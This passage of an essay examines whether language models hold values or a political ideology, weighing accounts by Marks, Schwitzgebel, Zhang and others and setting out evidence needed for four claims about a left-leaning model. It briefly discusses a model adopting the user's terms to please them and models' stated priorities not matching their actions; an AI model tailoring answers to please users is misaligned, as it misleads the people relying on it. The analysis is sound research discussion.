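The default character can account for all three of the imaginary model's patterns. The Assistant may favour a carbon tax, have no view on rent control and like to adopt the user's terms. But an explanation that fits any pattern after the fact is of little use unless it also makes predictions. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to give a certain answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. Training a model only to oppose rent control should then also shift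 its answers on other issues where opponents of rent control tend to agree. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

### Values as reliable tendencies

Some philosophers think a belief or value is a pattern of behaviour, whatever produces it. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste for buying them. They may still keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend who is proud of a new pair, but exceptions with a good explanation don't count against the belief.

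Schwitzgebel thinks real belief also involves conscious experience. To talk about language models without settling whether they are conscious, he defines a "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour. A model has a belief* in a claim if it

- consistently affirms the claim when asked;
- often writes text that fits the claim when it is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance of it;
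- draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- keeps to it unless it receives new evidence.

In 2025 he judged that models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He sets no exact threshold, because people are inconsistent too, and recommends asking whether the description is good enough for the purpose at hand.

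This account fits values equally well. The imaginary model could count as valuing a carbon tax even if it wrote a speech against one on request, because the request explains the exception. Nothing similar explains its reversals on rent control, since a paraphrase gives it no reason to change its position. On immigration, it reliably follows the user's vocabulary rather than favouring any particular policy.

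In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences across diverse contexts, and claim to have found such values. They sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with 95,000 responses to the World Values Survey. Individual answers varied, but each model's answers clustered around a stable centre. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

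A stable centre is weak evidence by itself, because any average over that many answers will be stable. If a model answered 150,000 yes/no questions at random, its share of "yes" would have a standard error of only about 0.13 percentage points. The centre would be better evidence of a value if it stayed in place across question formats and types of scenario. Its distance from every country could also come partly from response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found to be much stronger in models than in people.

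Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties what he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to a conversation and its memory, not to the model in the abstract. If a model supported rent control in one conversation and opposed it in another, that would then be no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. But "ChatGPT is left-wing" would become a claim about how many of its conversations are left-wing, which is not the claim most people want to test.

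The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied answers. This would explain why the imaginary model adopts the user's terms on immigration, but not the reversals on rent control, unless the paraphrases hint at what the user wants to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is under different prompts.

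### Why consistency is not enough

Moore and colleagues treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value. This is reasonable if it allows for some exceptions, since hardly anyone would have values if perfect consistency were required. But consistency can't be sufficient, because the text of a printed leaflet in favour of a carbon tax never changes, and the leaflet doesn't value anything.

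Someone who supports a carbon tax because they care about the climate should become less keen on a particular tax if they learn that it would raise emissions. They should also take some interest in other ways of cutting emissions. Researchers could test a model that consistently supports a carbon tax by describing such a tax without naming it, then describing a policy called a carbon tax that does nothing for the climate. If the model supports only the second policy, its consistency is a response to the words "carbon tax". This is a realistic worry, because GPT-4o-mini gave near-identical moral ratings to the "shame" and "shave" versions of one sentence.

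A model could be committed to a carbon tax without having an ideology, which connects positions on many issues. Some conservatives also support a carbon tax because they prefer markets to regulation. To show that a model has an ideology, researchers would have to use its answers on some issues to predict its answers on others, and the predictions would have to be more accurate than simple guesses based on the model's tendency to agree with statements or on the user's politics.

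### How far the comparison with people goes

People's answers also shift with wording. For example, more people say they would "not allow" a speech than say they would "forbid" it. Researchers don't usually conclude from this that people have no values. Converse came close to that conclusion on many political issues, but Zaller and Feldman rejected it. So a wording effect alone isn't enough to deny that a model has values, unless we are willing to deny that people have them too.

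The comparison between models and people is weaker in other respects. Researchers can ask a model the same question in thousands of separate conversations, which measures its answers far more precisely than any survey measures one person's. But people are consistent partly because they remember what they said before. A model could reconcile two conflicting answers on rent control if a researcher showed it both in one conversation, but without a memory feature, it would not carry that reconciliation into the next conversation.

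If a person tells an interviewer that they care about the climate, we can also look at how they vote, what they buy and what they have given up for it. With a model, we have only its outputs. These now include actions, since many models carry out long tasks with software tools, but as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the user sets the goals. If a model spends a week organising a campaign for a carbon tax, that is better evidence of the user's politics than of the model's. Choices that the user leaves open would be the most useful evidence, and even there, what models say about their priorities is often a poor guide to what they do.

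### Four claims about a left-leaning model

People who call a model left-wing may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This answer leaned left | The prompt, the full answer and a clear standard for what counts as left-leaning |
| This model leans left under these prompts | Repeated answers to a fixed set of questions, with paraphrases, reversed statements and different option orders |
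| This model leans left in ordinary use | A representative sample of real requests, answered with the product's usual instructions and memory |
| This model has a left-wing ideology | Positions on many issues that persist across wordings and tasks, respond to relevant facts, and predict its answers on new issues |

The imaginary model shows why evidence for one claim may not support the next. Suppose each left-leaning answer scores +1, each right-leaning answer scores −1, and the model's answers on rent control are evenly split. A test that gives the three issues equal weight and always uses the term "undocumented migrants" would produce an average of $(1+0+1)/3$, or about +0.67. That would be good evidence that the model leans left under those prompts.

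Now suppose that 80% of real political requests are about immigration, 10% about a carbon tax and 10% about rent control, and that 70% of the users who ask about immigration write "illegal immigrants". The average for immigration is $0.3-0.7=-0.4$, so the overall average is

$$0.8 \times (-0.4) + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = -0.22.$$

The same model leans left on the test and right in ordinary use. Neither average is evidence of an ideology, because most of the lean in ordinary use comes from the users' vocabulary.

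A political lean in a model's ordinary answers can matter even if the model has no values, because it affects what millions of people read. Conversely, a model with firm left-wing tendencies might give balanced answers in ordinary use if its developer instructed it to present both sides. To find out whether the tendencies were still there, researchers would have to remove the instruction and test the model again.
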